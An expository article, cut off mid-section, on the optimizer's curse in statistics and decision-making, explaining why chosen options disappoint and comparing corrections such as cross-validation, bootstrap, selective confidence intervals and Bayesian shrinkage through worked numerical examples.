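# Correcting over-optimistic optimization with Bayesian shrinkage, robust optimization and conformal prediction

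## Why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. It arises wherever someone scores a set of options and takes the top one, as when a company ranks investments, a transport ministry chooses roads, a charity evaluator compares programs, or planning software searches millions of possible schedules. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which showed that anyone who takes such estimates at face value should expect disappointment on average, and that selection alone is enough to cause it.

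Others had noticed the effect before. Rasmusen (1992) recounts Brown's 1974 observation that a company's estimates for the projects it adopts will look over-optimistic in hindsight, because it never adopts the projects with low measured values. Harrison and March (1984) called the gap between result and estimate "postdecision surprise". Auction theorists call a closely related effect the winner's curse. When several bidders guess at the value of the same item, the highest bidder has usually guessed too high. Many statisticians now use that name for the optimizer's curse as well.

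Several corrections leave the predictive model as it is and change only how its estimates are used to make a decision. Shrinkage, Smith and Winkler's own remedy, pulls each estimate toward a typical value before the estimates are compared. Robust optimization chooses the decision with the best worst case over a set of plausible parameter values, and distributionally robust optimization does the same over a set of plausible probability distributions. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build sets of plausible values.

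### Estimates, errors and disappointment

An estimate is a number an analyst computes from limited evidence, in place of a true value that nobody can observe at the time. A probability distribution lists the values an uncertain quantity may take and how likely each is. The most familiar is the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve centered on its mean, with a standard deviation that measures its spread. About two thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% within two.

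An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average to zero over many repetitions of the same study. Its standard error is the standard deviation of those errors. A prior is the distribution an analyst assigns to the true value before seeing the estimate, usually based on experience with similar cases.

A decision's modeled value is its estimated value beforehand, and its realized value is the value it turns out to have. Expected disappointment is the average of modeled value minus realized value for the chosen option. Realized value also includes luck that no analysis could foresee, such as bad weather in a new resort's opening season. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer, separates out this luck by defining the "true" value as the expected value that an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The luck averages to zero, so a calculation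 of expected disappointment can use the true value instead of the realized value.

### Why the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high

Suppose two options are both worth exactly 0, and each one's estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is unbiased. The higher estimate is +1 unless both are −1, which happens one time in four, so its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Someone who picks the option with the higher estimate and takes that estimate at face value therefore expects 0.5 on average but always gets 0.

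The general argument is nearly as short, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets it out. Write V for an option's estimate and μ for its true value. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then V<sub>k</sub> is at least as large as V<sub>m</sub>, because k has the highest estimate, and μ<sub>k</sub> is at most μ<sub>m</sub>, because m is the best option. Subtracting gives

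V<sub>k</sub> − μ<sub>k</sub> ≥ V<sub>m</sub> − μ<sub>m</sub>.

Averaged over the possible errors, the right side is zero, because m does not depend on the estimates and its own estimate is unbiased. The average of the left side is the expected disappointment, which therefore cannot be negative and is zero only if the estimates pick out m every time.

Each option's estimate is right on average if the option is fixed in advance. The estimate for the chosen option k is too high on average, because k is chosen after the errors have occurred, and an option with a large positive error is more likely to be chosen.

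*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which studies experiments that compare several treatments, uses Jensen's inequality to reach a slightly different result. For a convex function such as the maximum, the average of the maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. So the highest estimate overshoots, on average, even the true value of the best option. An analyst who picked the right option would still tend to overestimate its value.

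Pessimistic errors occur mostly in forecasts for rejected options, which are never built, so those errors are not observed and cannot offset the optimistic ones. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) makes this point about roads and railways. An auditor who compares forecasts with results sees only the selected projects, and will find an optimistic bias even if the forecasters had none.

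### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from choosing that option is also 0.85. With 30 options, it rises to about 2.

Options of equal value are the extreme case. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values a fixed distance apart, keeping the standard deviation of the errors at 1. The results they printed in 2006 were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them. Selected rows from the correction follow.

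| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment, 2006 (wrong) | Expected disappointment, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

According to the 2006 figures, an analyst whose options differ by about one standard error could nearly ignore the problem. With the corrected figures, that analyst chooses the best option 73% of the time but still overstates its value by more than half a standard error on average. The effect is negligible only when the options are so far apart that the choice is hardly in doubt.

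These figures assume independent errors. If the options share a source of error, such as a fuel price forecast, the shared part shifts all the estimates together and does not change which one ranks highest, so the curse is weaker.

It is harder to establish how much of the disappointment in real projects comes from selection, because deliberate optimism has much the same effect. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his associates have argued that persistent overruns in infrastructure must reflect misrepresentation by the projects' promoters. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs but show that the overruns alone do not prove it. In *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) fitted statistical models to 5,610 transport infrastructure projects with a total cost overrun of $2.77 billion. They attributed only about 24% of the overrun to systematic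 bias, leaving roughly three quarters to selection, which involves no dishonesty. This split depends on their models, because the data contain no realized costs for the rejected projects.

Research on data-driven decisions has a similar problem. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers, published over a decade in *Management Science*, that report gains from a data-driven policy. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what the new policy would have achieved. Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range in published work on refugee matching. The models in this simulation had biases as well as random noise, so the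 optimizer's curse alone does not account for the full 60%. Real matching programs can still achieve gains, which another team has since established with a method that does not rely on a predictive model.

### An honest forecast, a better choice, protection from a bad outcome

People trying to correct the optimizer's curse may want a realistic forecast of what the chosen option will deliver, a better choice of option, or protection from a bad outcome. A method that is good for one of these goals can be useless for another.

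A treasury that has to budget for a list of approved roads needs an unbiased forecast of their cost. For this reason, some countries add a fixed percentage, an "uplift", to every cost estimate. A uniform uplift makes the budget more accurate, but Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that it doesn't change which projects get built if the number of projects stays the same, because their ranking stays the same. They also prove that a stricter cutoff for approval increases both the average overestimate and the average true payoff of the approved projects.

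The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026). He stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic valuation and does not mean that the optimizer is deciding badly. That holds when all the estimates are about equally reliable, because the option with the highest estimate is then still the best bet and only its estimated value needs to be lowered.

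When some estimates are less reliable than others, the optimizer's curse can lead to a worse choice as well as an inflated forecast. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows this with a simulation of 30 imaginary charity programs. Their true effects come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half are "grounded" programs, whose estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50. The other half are "speculative" programs, whose errors are four times as large and whose true effects are no better on average. Over ten thousand runs, a speculative program had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and in most of those cases the best-looking grounded program would have been the better pick. Ignoring the speculative programs saved nearly twice as many lives as following the ranking. Lowering every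 estimate by the same amount would not help, because the ranking would stay the same.

Berman and colleagues give these differences an exact form. Regret is the value lost relative to the decision that would have been best in hindsight. They show that

(highest estimate − true value of the chosen option) − (highest estimate − true value of the best option) = regret.

The first bracket is the disappointment. Smith and Winkler's two sets of figures illustrate the identity. The wrong numbers from 2006 closely match the second bracket, the average excess of the highest estimate over the value of the best option. If the faulty simulation measured that excess, the gap between the two columns is the average regret, which at distance 1 is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32.

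Regret depends only on which option the decision-maker picks, not on its estimated value. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, choosing by uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments really differed. Cross-fitting, which selects the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with another, forecast the winner's value best when the treatments were similar. The simulated treatments were equally noisy, which is the case most favorable to choosing by uncorrected estimates.

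A company may pick the project with the highest expected return, forecast that return without bias, and still go bankrupt from a single bad outcome, because both the choice and the forecast concern averages. A company that cannot survive such an outcome may reasonably give up some expected return for a better worst case. The amount it gives up is called the price of robustness. A worst-case value is pessimistic by design, so a budget should not use it as the expected result.

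### Predict-then-optimize and two alternatives

Much applied work on decisions under uncertainty uses predict-then-optimize. An analyst fits a model to predict unknown quantities such as demand, travel times or returns, usually by minimizing the average squared error, then gives the predictions to an optimizer as if they were the true values. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, notes that better predictions do not necessarily lead to better decisions, because a prediction error can affect the decision a great deal or not at all.

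Decision-focused learning addresses this problem by training the predictive model to produce good decisions, even if its predictions become less accurate. Most such methods minimize average regret, according to *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), so they give no particular protection in the worst cases.

Mild optimization weakens the search instead of correcting the estimates, so it deliberately stops short of the option with the highest modeled value. The idea has drawn most interest in AI safety, where researchers worry that a system will pursue a flawed measure of human values too hard. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models that danger mathematically and presents the model as a reason to limit optimization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), however, predicts that the method would lose too much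 performance to be worthwhile.

### The three-project example

One small problem is enough to compare the corrections. An investor can divide one unit of budget among three projects, A, B and C, in any proportion. The estimate of each project's return per unit of budget is unbiased, and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Project | Estimated return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
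| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 14 | 8 |

The investor also knows that the true returns of projects of this kind follow a normal distribution, called the prior, with mean 8 and standard deviation 3. About 95% of such projects have true returns between 2 and 14, so the estimate for C is at the upper edge of the usual range.

Let x<sub>A</sub>, x<sub>B</sub> and x<sub>C</sub> be the shares of the budget invested in A, B and C, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. The modeled value of a division is 10x<sub>A</sub> + 12x<sub>B</sub> + 14x<sub>C</sub>. The nominal solution is the division that maximizes this value, treating the estimates as exact and ignoring their standard errors and the prior. Moving budget from C to B lowers the modeled value by 2 per unit moved, and moving it from C to A lowers the value by 4, so the nominal solution puts everything in C, with a modeled value of 14.

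## Measuring how optimistic an optimized value is

In the three-project example, the nominal solution has a modeled value of 14. Selection makes that figure too high on average, and an investor who wants to correct it first needs to know roughly by how much. Some methods of estimating the gap set data aside, while others use all the data but need assumptions about the errors.

### Why the best sample average is too high

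Optimizers often work from raw observations instead of ready-made estimates. A shop deciding how many units to order may have records of demand on n past days. Sample average approximation picks the order quantity that would have earned the most on average over those days.

The argument for a list of options carries over to this setting. Write F̂(x) for the average profit of decision x over the sample, which is unbiased for any x fixed in advance, and F(x) for its true expected profit. Let x̂ be the decision that maximizes F̂ and x* the one that maximizes F. Averaged over possible samples,

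E[F̂(x̂)] ≥ E[F̂(x*)] = F(x*) ≥ E[F(x̂)].

The difference between the two ends is the expected disappointment.

The gap tends to grow with the number of things the optimizer can adjust. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) fitted rules that predict a wine's quality score from 12 chemical properties, using a loss that ignores small errors. Lower loss is better, so an optimistic estimate is one that is too low. They fitted each rule to 650 wines and approximated its true loss using the other 5,848. A rule with 13 parameters had an average loss of 0.342 on the 650 wines and 0.367 on the rest. With 92 parameters, the loss fell to 0.244 on the 650 wines but rose to 0.568 on the rest.

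### Held-out data and cross-validation

The simplest estimate of the gap uses data that had no part in the decision. The analyst splits the observations at random, optimizes on one part and computes the chosen decision's average value on the other. The choice does not depend on the errors in the held-out part, so those errors still average to zero and the held-out value is unbiased. Subtracting it from the modeled value estimates the gap.

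This method needs very few assumptions, but the held-out data can't be used to choose the decision. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the analyst therefore has to choose between a worse decision and a noisier forecast. The held-out data also becomes less reliable as a check when it is reused. If an analyst scores twenty candidate decisions on it and reports the best score, that score is again biased toward optimism because it was selected for being the best.

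Cross-validation uses the data more fully. It divides them into K parts, or folds, runs the optimizer K times with a different fold left out each time, and averages the results on the omitted folds. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single observation. Each run uses less data than the final decision will, so the estimate is usually pessimistic. Iyengar and colleagues show that with n observations this bias is roughly proportional to 1/((K − 1)n), so it matters little when data are plentiful.

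It can matter a lot when they are scarce. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) gives an example in which a planner can accept or reject each of 100 options. Accepting each of 14 good options adds 1 to the total, and accepting each of the other 86 subtracts 1. The planner has three noisy observations of each option, with an error variance of 2, and accepts every option whose average is positive. The table gives averages over a million simulations.

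| Estimate of the plan's total value | Average |
|---|---|
| Modeled value, uncorrected | 18.36 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | −1.86 |
| Gupta and colleagues' correction | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

Rejecting everything is worth 0, so a planner who relied on cross-validation would discard a plan with positive value. The cross-validation figure is accurate for a different plan, one based on only two observations per option, which is worth −1.87.

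### The parametric bootstrap

A parametric bootstrap estimates the gap. The analyst treats the estimates as the true values and simulates new estimates around them, using the known standard errors. The optimizer chooses from each simulated set, and the analyst records how far the chosen option's simulated estimate exceeds its assumed true value. The average excess is the estimated gap.

For the three projects, the winner's simulated estimate is too high by 3.9 on average, so the corrected forecast is 14 − 3.9 = 10.1. The bootstrap corrects the forecast but gives no reason to switch to B, even though B's estimate of 12 is now higher. The 3.9 is an average over all simulated winners, and B's estimate would also need a correction if the investor chose B for its high estimate.

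The simulation needs no extra data, but it relies on correct assumptions about the errors. It also tends to underestimate the gap when the options are close in value. Estimates are more spread out than the true values, so the simulated options are easier to tell apart than the real ones. If two options are exactly equal and their estimates equally noisy, the bootstrap estimate averages only about 70% of the expected disappointment.

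*Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2005) applied the idea to many small decisions at once. In its example, each school district adopts whichever of two teaching methods tested better there. Averaging the winners' scores overstates the national result, because choosing the winner biases each district's score upward and these biases don't cancel. In simulations with 20 districts and three observations per method, the bootstrap estimate was less biased than the uncorrected one and about as biased as the estimate from a Bayesian model that pooled information across districts.

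Removing bias this way can make an estimate less precise. Berman and colleagues warn that a corrected estimate may vary so much that a company can no longer tell whether the winner beats its current product.

### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

Iyengar and colleagues replace repeated optimization with a formula. It covers decisions that depend on a set of parameters θ fitted to n observations. Write A for the true expected cost of the resulting decision and Â for its average cost on the sample. Then, up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n,

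A ≈ E[Â] − (1/n) E[∇h(ξ) · IF(ξ)].

Here ∇h(ξ) is the gradient of the cost on observation ξ with respect to θ, and IF(ξ) is the influence function, which measures how the fitted θ moves if ξ gets slightly more weight. Giving an observation more weight usually moves θ in a direction that lowers the cost on that observation, so the product is negative and subtracting it raises the estimated cost. The correction is large when single observations can move θ a long way.

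For sample average approximation without constraints, the correction equals Tr(I<sup>−1</sup>J)/n, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, I is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected cost, and J is the average of the gradient times its own transpose. For example, suppose the goal is to choose x to minimize the expected value of (x − ξ)<sup>2</sup>, where ξ has variance σ<sup>2</sup>. Sample average approximation picks the sample mean, whose cost averages σ<sup>2</sup>(1 − 1/n) on the sample and σ<sup>2</sup>(1 + 1/n) on new data, a gap of 2σ<sup>2</sup>/n. The formula gives the same gap, since I = 2 and J = 4σ<sup>2</sup>.

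The analyst solves the problem once, computes the derivatives at the solution and adds the correction. The method assumes independent observations from the same distribution, a known and reasonably smooth cost function, and a solution very close to the optimum. Linear problems such as the three-project example need smoothing first, because their second derivatives are zero.

In a simulated portfolio problem with 10 assets and 50 observations, the sample cost was too low by 0.091. The criterion's correction was off by 0.005 on average, and the correction from five-fold cross-validation was off by 0.025. The criterion did worse on the wine rule with 92 parameters, where 650 observations were too few for a stable influence function. It estimated the cost at 0.404, below the true value of 0.568, while five-fold cross-validation's estimate was too high, at 0.729.

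Computing such an estimate separately for each decision rule can change which rule an analyst chooses, because some rules produce more optimistic values than others. Iyengar and colleagues used the criterion to set a limit on portfolio weights. It identified the best limit in 65% of 200 trials, compared with 6% for the uncorrected sample cost. Ten-fold cross-validation did so in 63% but needed about ten times as much computing.

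### Measuring optimism by adding noise

The correction that came so close in the 100-option example uses all the data and needs no second derivatives. Noisier estimates give an optimizer more lucky errors to select, so the modeled value of the optimum rises with the noise. Gupta and colleagues show that the rate of this rise, added up over all the estimates, equals the optimism in the modeled value. For a plan that optimizes the raw estimates, their method amounts to the following steps:

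1. Solve the problem and note the modeled value.
2. Increase the noise in one estimate by a small fraction ε. If its standard error is s, this means adding a random normal number with mean 0 and variance ((1 + ε)<sup>2</sup> − 1)s<sup>2</sup>. Solve the problem again.
3. Average the change in the optimal value over many such draws and divide by ε.
4. Do the same for every other estimate, add up the results and subtract the total from the modeled value.

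The method requires an objective that is linear in the unknown quantities, and the errors in their estimates should be roughly normal with known standard errors. Changing one estimate must also leave most of the solution unchanged. The method uses all the data, but in its basic form it solves the problem again for every estimate and every draw. Its relative error shrinks as the number of uncertain quantities grows, even if data on each one remain scarce, so it suits a problem with hundreds of prices or routes much better than one with three projects.

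Gupta and colleagues tested the correction on a plan for drones that carry defibrillators to cardiac arrests in Ontario, with 31 possible depots. As the number of simulated emergencies rose from 50 to 3,200, the correction's bias shrank toward zero, but the bias of two-fold cross-validation did not. The plan chosen with the correction saved 1.43% more time overall than the plan chosen by cross-validation, and 13.8% more for patients over 600 seconds from a depot.

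### Confidence intervals for a selected winner

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, a rate called coverage. An ordinary interval around a winner's estimate can have lower coverage because it ignores that the winner was selected for its high estimate. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) construct intervals that restore the 95% coverage.

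Their conditional intervals take as given which option won. In the three-project example, C wins only if its estimate exceeds B's estimate of 12, so the analyst compares the observed 14 with the part of the normal curve above 12. Because 14 is close to that minimum, it is weak evidence that C is good. The corresponding point estimate, designed to be too high as often as too low, is −6.6. The conditional 95% interval runs from below −100 to about 27, whereas the ordinary interval runs from −1.7 to 29.7. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) calls this the exploding interval problem, which arises when the winner's lead is small relative to its standard error.

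A simultaneous interval avoids this extreme width. It covers all three projects at once with 95% probability, so it also covers whichever one wins. For C it runs from about −5 to 33. Andrews and colleagues' hybrid method combines the two approaches, but *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that it gives up the conditional guarantee, so its 95% coverage holds on average over the options that might have won, not for each winner separately. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid intervals wider than necessary in their simulations. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) obtained shorter intervals by adding some randomness to the selection, which barely reduced the quality of the options selected.

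Companies that run many experiments launch the features that tested well and add up their measured effects, so they have to correct a total instead of a single winner's estimate. Minyong Lee and Milan Shen of Airbnb derived a correction for this total. If an experiment has true effect a and standard error s, and the company launches the feature when its estimate exceeds c, the experiment adds s·φ((c − a)/s) to the expected bias, where φ is the standard normal density. The total expected bias is the sum of these terms over all experiments, including those that failed, because they too could have passed by luck.

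If a company tests 100 features that have no effect, with a standard error of 1, and counts only estimates above a threshold of 1.96, it will on average report a total gain of 100 × φ(1.96) = 5.8, all of which is bias. Lee and Shen's correction has to use the estimated effects in place of the unknown true ones, and in this example it subtracts too much, 10.8 on average. Repeating experiments, as Meta has done, gives a more direct check.

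### Telling the sources of a gap apart

A modeled value may be too high for reasons other than sampling noise, and different comparisons detect them. The model may be misspecified, as when an analyst assumes that demand follows a normal distribution but it has a long tail. Conditions may change after the data are collected. The objective may also omit something important, such as the upkeep of a bridge that is cheap to build.

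| Source of the gap | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Modeled value against true value in simulations where the model is exactly right |
| Misspecified model | Gap on held-out data against the gap in those simulations |
| Changed conditions | Value on held-out data from the same period against value on later data |
| Incomplete objective | Value of the objective against a separate measure of the outcome that matters |

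Sampling noise and misspecification both contribute to the gap on held-out data. A parametric bootstrap draws its data from the model itself, so its gap comes only from sampling noise. If the held-out gap is much larger, the model is probably wrong. Iyengar and colleagues make the same comparison with formulas, estimating the cost once assuming the model is right and once without that assumption. The difference measures misspecification by its effect on the decision. In their inventory example with nearly normal demand, the difference was much smaller for a normal model than for an exponential one.

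Held-out data show only part of the misspecification, because they record the results of past decisions. A refugee's file contains an employment outcome for only one city. The value of a new assignment therefore still depends on a model's predictions, and a second model fitted to held-out files can repeat the first one's errors. The illusory gains in the refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues came from such predictions.

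A random split cannot reveal a change in conditions, because both parts come from the same period. An analyst can instead optimize on older data and evaluate on newer data. This measures how much past changes worsened results, but the next change may be larger. More data of either kind will not show that an objective is incomplete if the analyst uses that same objective for the evaluation. The Ontario plan minimizes response time, so an analyst could forecast response times perfectly and still not know how many patients would survive.

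## Shrinking the estimates toward a prior before choosing

Shrinkage corrects every estimate before the analyst compares the options, so it can change the decision, whereas measuring the gap only corrects the forecast for a decision the optimizer has already made. The analyst specifies a prior for the true values, combines it with the estimates, and picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

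### The posterior mean and the shrinkage factor

Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence. It multiplies the prior density of each possible true value by the probability of the observed estimate if that value were correct. Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution.

Write μ for an option's true value, V for its estimate and s for the standard error. Let the prior have mean μ<sub>0</sub> and standard deviation τ. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the posterior density of μ is proportional to

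exp(−(μ − μ<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>/2τ<sup>2</sup>) × exp(−(V − μ)<sup>2</sup>/2s<sup>2</sup>).

The combined exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is normal as well, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

(μ<sub>0</sub> − μ)/τ<sup>2</sup> + (V − μ)/s<sup>2</sup> = 0,

and solving for μ gives the posterior mean

v = bV + (1 − b)μ<sub>0</sub>, with b = τ<sup>2</sup>/(τ<sup>2</sup> + s<sup>2</sup>).

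The shrinkage factor b is the weight on the estimate. It is close to 1 when the standard error is small compared with the spread of true values, and close to 0 when the standard error is large by comparison. The posterior variance is bs<sup>2</sup>.

In the three-project example the prior mean is 8 and the prior variance is 9.

| Project | Estimate | Standard error | Shrinkage factor | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
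|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9.80 | 0.95 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 9/25 = 0.36 | 9.44 | 2.40 |
| C | 14 | 8 | 9/73 = 0.12 | 8.74 | 2.81 |

Shrinkage completely reverses the ranking. C's estimate is 6 above the prior mean, but shrinkage reduces that gap to 0.74, so the investor moves the whole budget from C to A and expects 9.80 instead of 14. C still has about a 36% chance of being better than A. Its estimate would have to exceed 22.6 for its posterior mean to be higher than A's.

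A wins because it has the highest posterior mean, although it is also the safest of the three. If C's estimate had been 23, its posterior mean would have been 9.85 and C would have ranked first, even though its posterior standard deviation is three times A's. Shrinkage on its own does not protect against a bad outcome, although some distributionally robust methods use the posterior to build their ambiguity sets.

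### Why the chosen option no longer disappoints on average

An unbiased estimate is right on average over its possible errors, with the true value held fixed. The posterior mean is right on average over the possible true values, with the estimates held fixed. Because selection depends only on the estimates, the posterior mean is still right on average for the chosen option.

Let k be the option with the highest posterior mean. The estimates determine k, and the expected value of μ<sub>k</sub> given the estimates is v<sub>k</sub> by definition. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every set of estimates, and so zero overall. No other rule for choosing an option from the estimates has a higher expected true value, because k has the highest posterior mean for every set of estimates.

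Suppose the investor faces many sets of three projects, with true returns that follow the prior and the same three standard errors as before. Choosing the highest estimate each time gives an average modeled value of 12.97 and an average true value of 9.36. Choosing the highest posterior mean gives 9.69 for both. An investor who knew the true returns would average 10.54.

Shrinkage biases individual estimates, underrating exceptional projects and overrating poor ones. These errors average to zero only across projects whose true returns follow the prior. With a prior mean of 8, for example, a project with a true return of 14, estimated with a standard error of 4, has a posterior mean that averages only 8 + 0.36 × 6 ≈ 10.2.

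Dawid argued in 1994 that a winner needs no further correction for having been selected, because the posterior already takes the observed data into account. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) works out when this holds for experiments at Meta. Suppose each experiment has its own true effect, drawn from the prior, and the company keeps only results that pass some threshold. Restricting attention to those results divides both the joint probability of effect and estimate and the probability of the estimate by the overall probability of passing. The posterior is the ratio of the two, so the divisor cancels and selection leaves the posterior unchanged.

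The cancellation fails if one fixed effect produces many results and the analyst sees only the good ones. Mudd and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a single change to a recommender system several times. If the analyst estimates the change's effect only from the tests that passed, the analysis has to model the selection, because the probability of passing depends on that effect. The analysis doesn't need to model the selection if the company tests many different changes once each.

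### Equal, unequal and shared errors

If every option has the same prior and the same standard error, shrinkage reduces every estimate's distance from the prior mean by the same proportion. This corrects the forecast's over-optimism but leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged.

Shrinkage can change the ranking when standard errors differ, as they do among the imaginary charities that titotal simulated. The prior mean there is zero, so shrinkage multiplies each estimate by a factor between 0 and 1. The grounded programs' errors are half as widely spread as the true effects, which gives a factor of 1/(1 + 0.5<sup>2</sup>) = 0.8. The speculative programs' errors are twice as widely spread as the true effects, which gives 1/(1 + 2<sup>2</sup>) = 0.2. A speculative program therefore needs an estimate four times as high to rank level with a grounded one.

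Choosing between the best-looking program of each type by their raw estimates was wrong in about 70% of runs. Choosing by the shrunken estimates picked a grounded program in 90% of runs and was right in 75%. It also saved more lives on average than ignoring speculative programs altogether, because it could still pick a speculative program whose estimate was high enough.

These factors depend on how much the true effects vary relative to the errors in the estimates. If the true effects of speculative programs also varied four times as much, those programs would get the same factor as grounded ones. An analyst who penalizes uncertainty without considering how much the true effects vary may therefore discard the options most likely to be exceptional.

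Estimates often share errors, for example when several malaria programs rely on the same figure for malaria deaths. The formula then needs matrices. If T is the covariance matrix of the true values under the prior and S that of the errors, the posterior means are

v = μ<sub>0</sub> + T(T + S)<sup>−1</sup>(V − μ<sub>0</sub>),

where v, V and μ<sub>0</sub> are now lists with one entry per option.

Suppose two options have independent true values with variance 1, and the errors in their estimates have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Shrinkage then keeps a fraction 1/(2 − ρ) of the difference between the estimates and 1/(2 + ρ) of their average. Both fractions are one half when the errors are independent, but with a correlation of 0.8, shrinkage keeps 83% of the difference and only 36% of the average. Shared errors make the comparison between options more reliable and the overall level less reliable.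 An analyst who assumes independence will therefore shrink the differences too much, as titotal warns.

In the three-project example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors for B and C would lower their posterior means to 9.12 and 8.49. The means would fall because both estimates are above the prior mean, and the correlation makes it more likely that a shared error raised them both.

### Estimating the prior from the options themselves

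Unlike the investor in the example, most analysts don't know the prior, but those with many similar options can estimate it, an approach called empirical Bayes. Estimates vary because the true values differ and because each estimate contains error, so the variance of the estimates is τ<sup>2</sup> + s<sup>2</sup>. If the estimates for 50 projects have a variance of 25 and each estimate has a standard error of 4, the true returns have a variance of about 25 − 16 = 9.

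The best-known result of this kind came from Willard James and Charles Stein in 1961. Take n independent estimates, each with a standard error of 1, and multiply all of them by

1 − (n − 2)/(V<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + V<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>).

James and Stein proved that with three or more estimates, this lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. Their proof uses no prior, but if the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ<sup>2</sup>, the fraction subtracted averages exactly 1/(τ<sup>2</sup> + 1), the weight Bayes' rule gives to the prior mean.

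The guarantee applies to the total error across all options, so shrinkage can still worsen the estimate for one outstanding option among many ordinary ones. This is a drawback when the goal is to find that option.

Tweedie's formula does without a normal prior. Let f(y) be the density of the estimates across all options, assuming they share a standard error s. The posterior mean of an option with estimate y is

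y + s<sup>2</sup> × (slope of log f at y).

The proof uses the fact that the density f is an average of normal curves centered on the possible true values μ. Differentiating f with respect to y multiplies each curve by (μ − y)/s<sup>2</sup>, so dividing the derivative by f gives (posterior mean − y)/s<sup>2</sup>. When f is itself normal, the formula reduces to the shrinkage factor above.

The formula uses only the observed estimates, so an analyst can smooth a histogram of them and measure its slope. The slope is negative in the upper tail, so the formula lowers the estimates there. But the winners are in this tail, where data are scarcest and the slope is hardest to measure.

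*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) applies an empirical Bayes correction to a live product. Its system rewrites the instructions of Ash, a mental health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, the company tested up to three new versions on randomly chosen users. Among the versions that passed safety checks, it kept the one with the largest measured gain in the share of users who returned the next day, or kept the old version if none did better. Multiplying the winning versions' gains together gives a total improvement of 29.4%.

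A normal prior was fitted to all 19 candidate versions, including the losers, because a prior fitted only to winners would have too high a mean. The fitted prior had a mean gain of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while a typical estimate had a standard error of 3.05%. Because the noise was larger than the real differences, shrinkage left the winners' estimates at only 12% to 43% of their original distance from the prior mean.

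Shrinkage reduced the estimated gain of the first round's winner from 5.91%, with a standard error of 5.00%, to 1.63%. The fifth round's winner had a lower initial estimate, 5.12%, but also a smaller standard error, 2.43%, and its estimate fell only to 2.56%. The corrected total was 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a bootstrap that drew true effects from the fitted prior. A simple parametric bootstrap treats the estimates as the true effects, which exaggerates their spread and underestimates the gap. Their bootstrap put the total at 11.1%. Both figures depend on the same fitted prior, and the interval treats that prior as exactly known, although 19 versions are too few to estimate it precisely.

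A hierarchical model deals with this last problem. It gives the prior's mean and standard deviation a distribution and estimates everything together, so uncertainty about the prior widens the intervals for each option. Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* that both Smith and Winkler's paper and *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* use hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

### Heavy tails and over-shrinking

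A normal prior assigns almost no probability to very large true effects. If such effects do sometimes occur, the analyst will dismiss real successes as luck.

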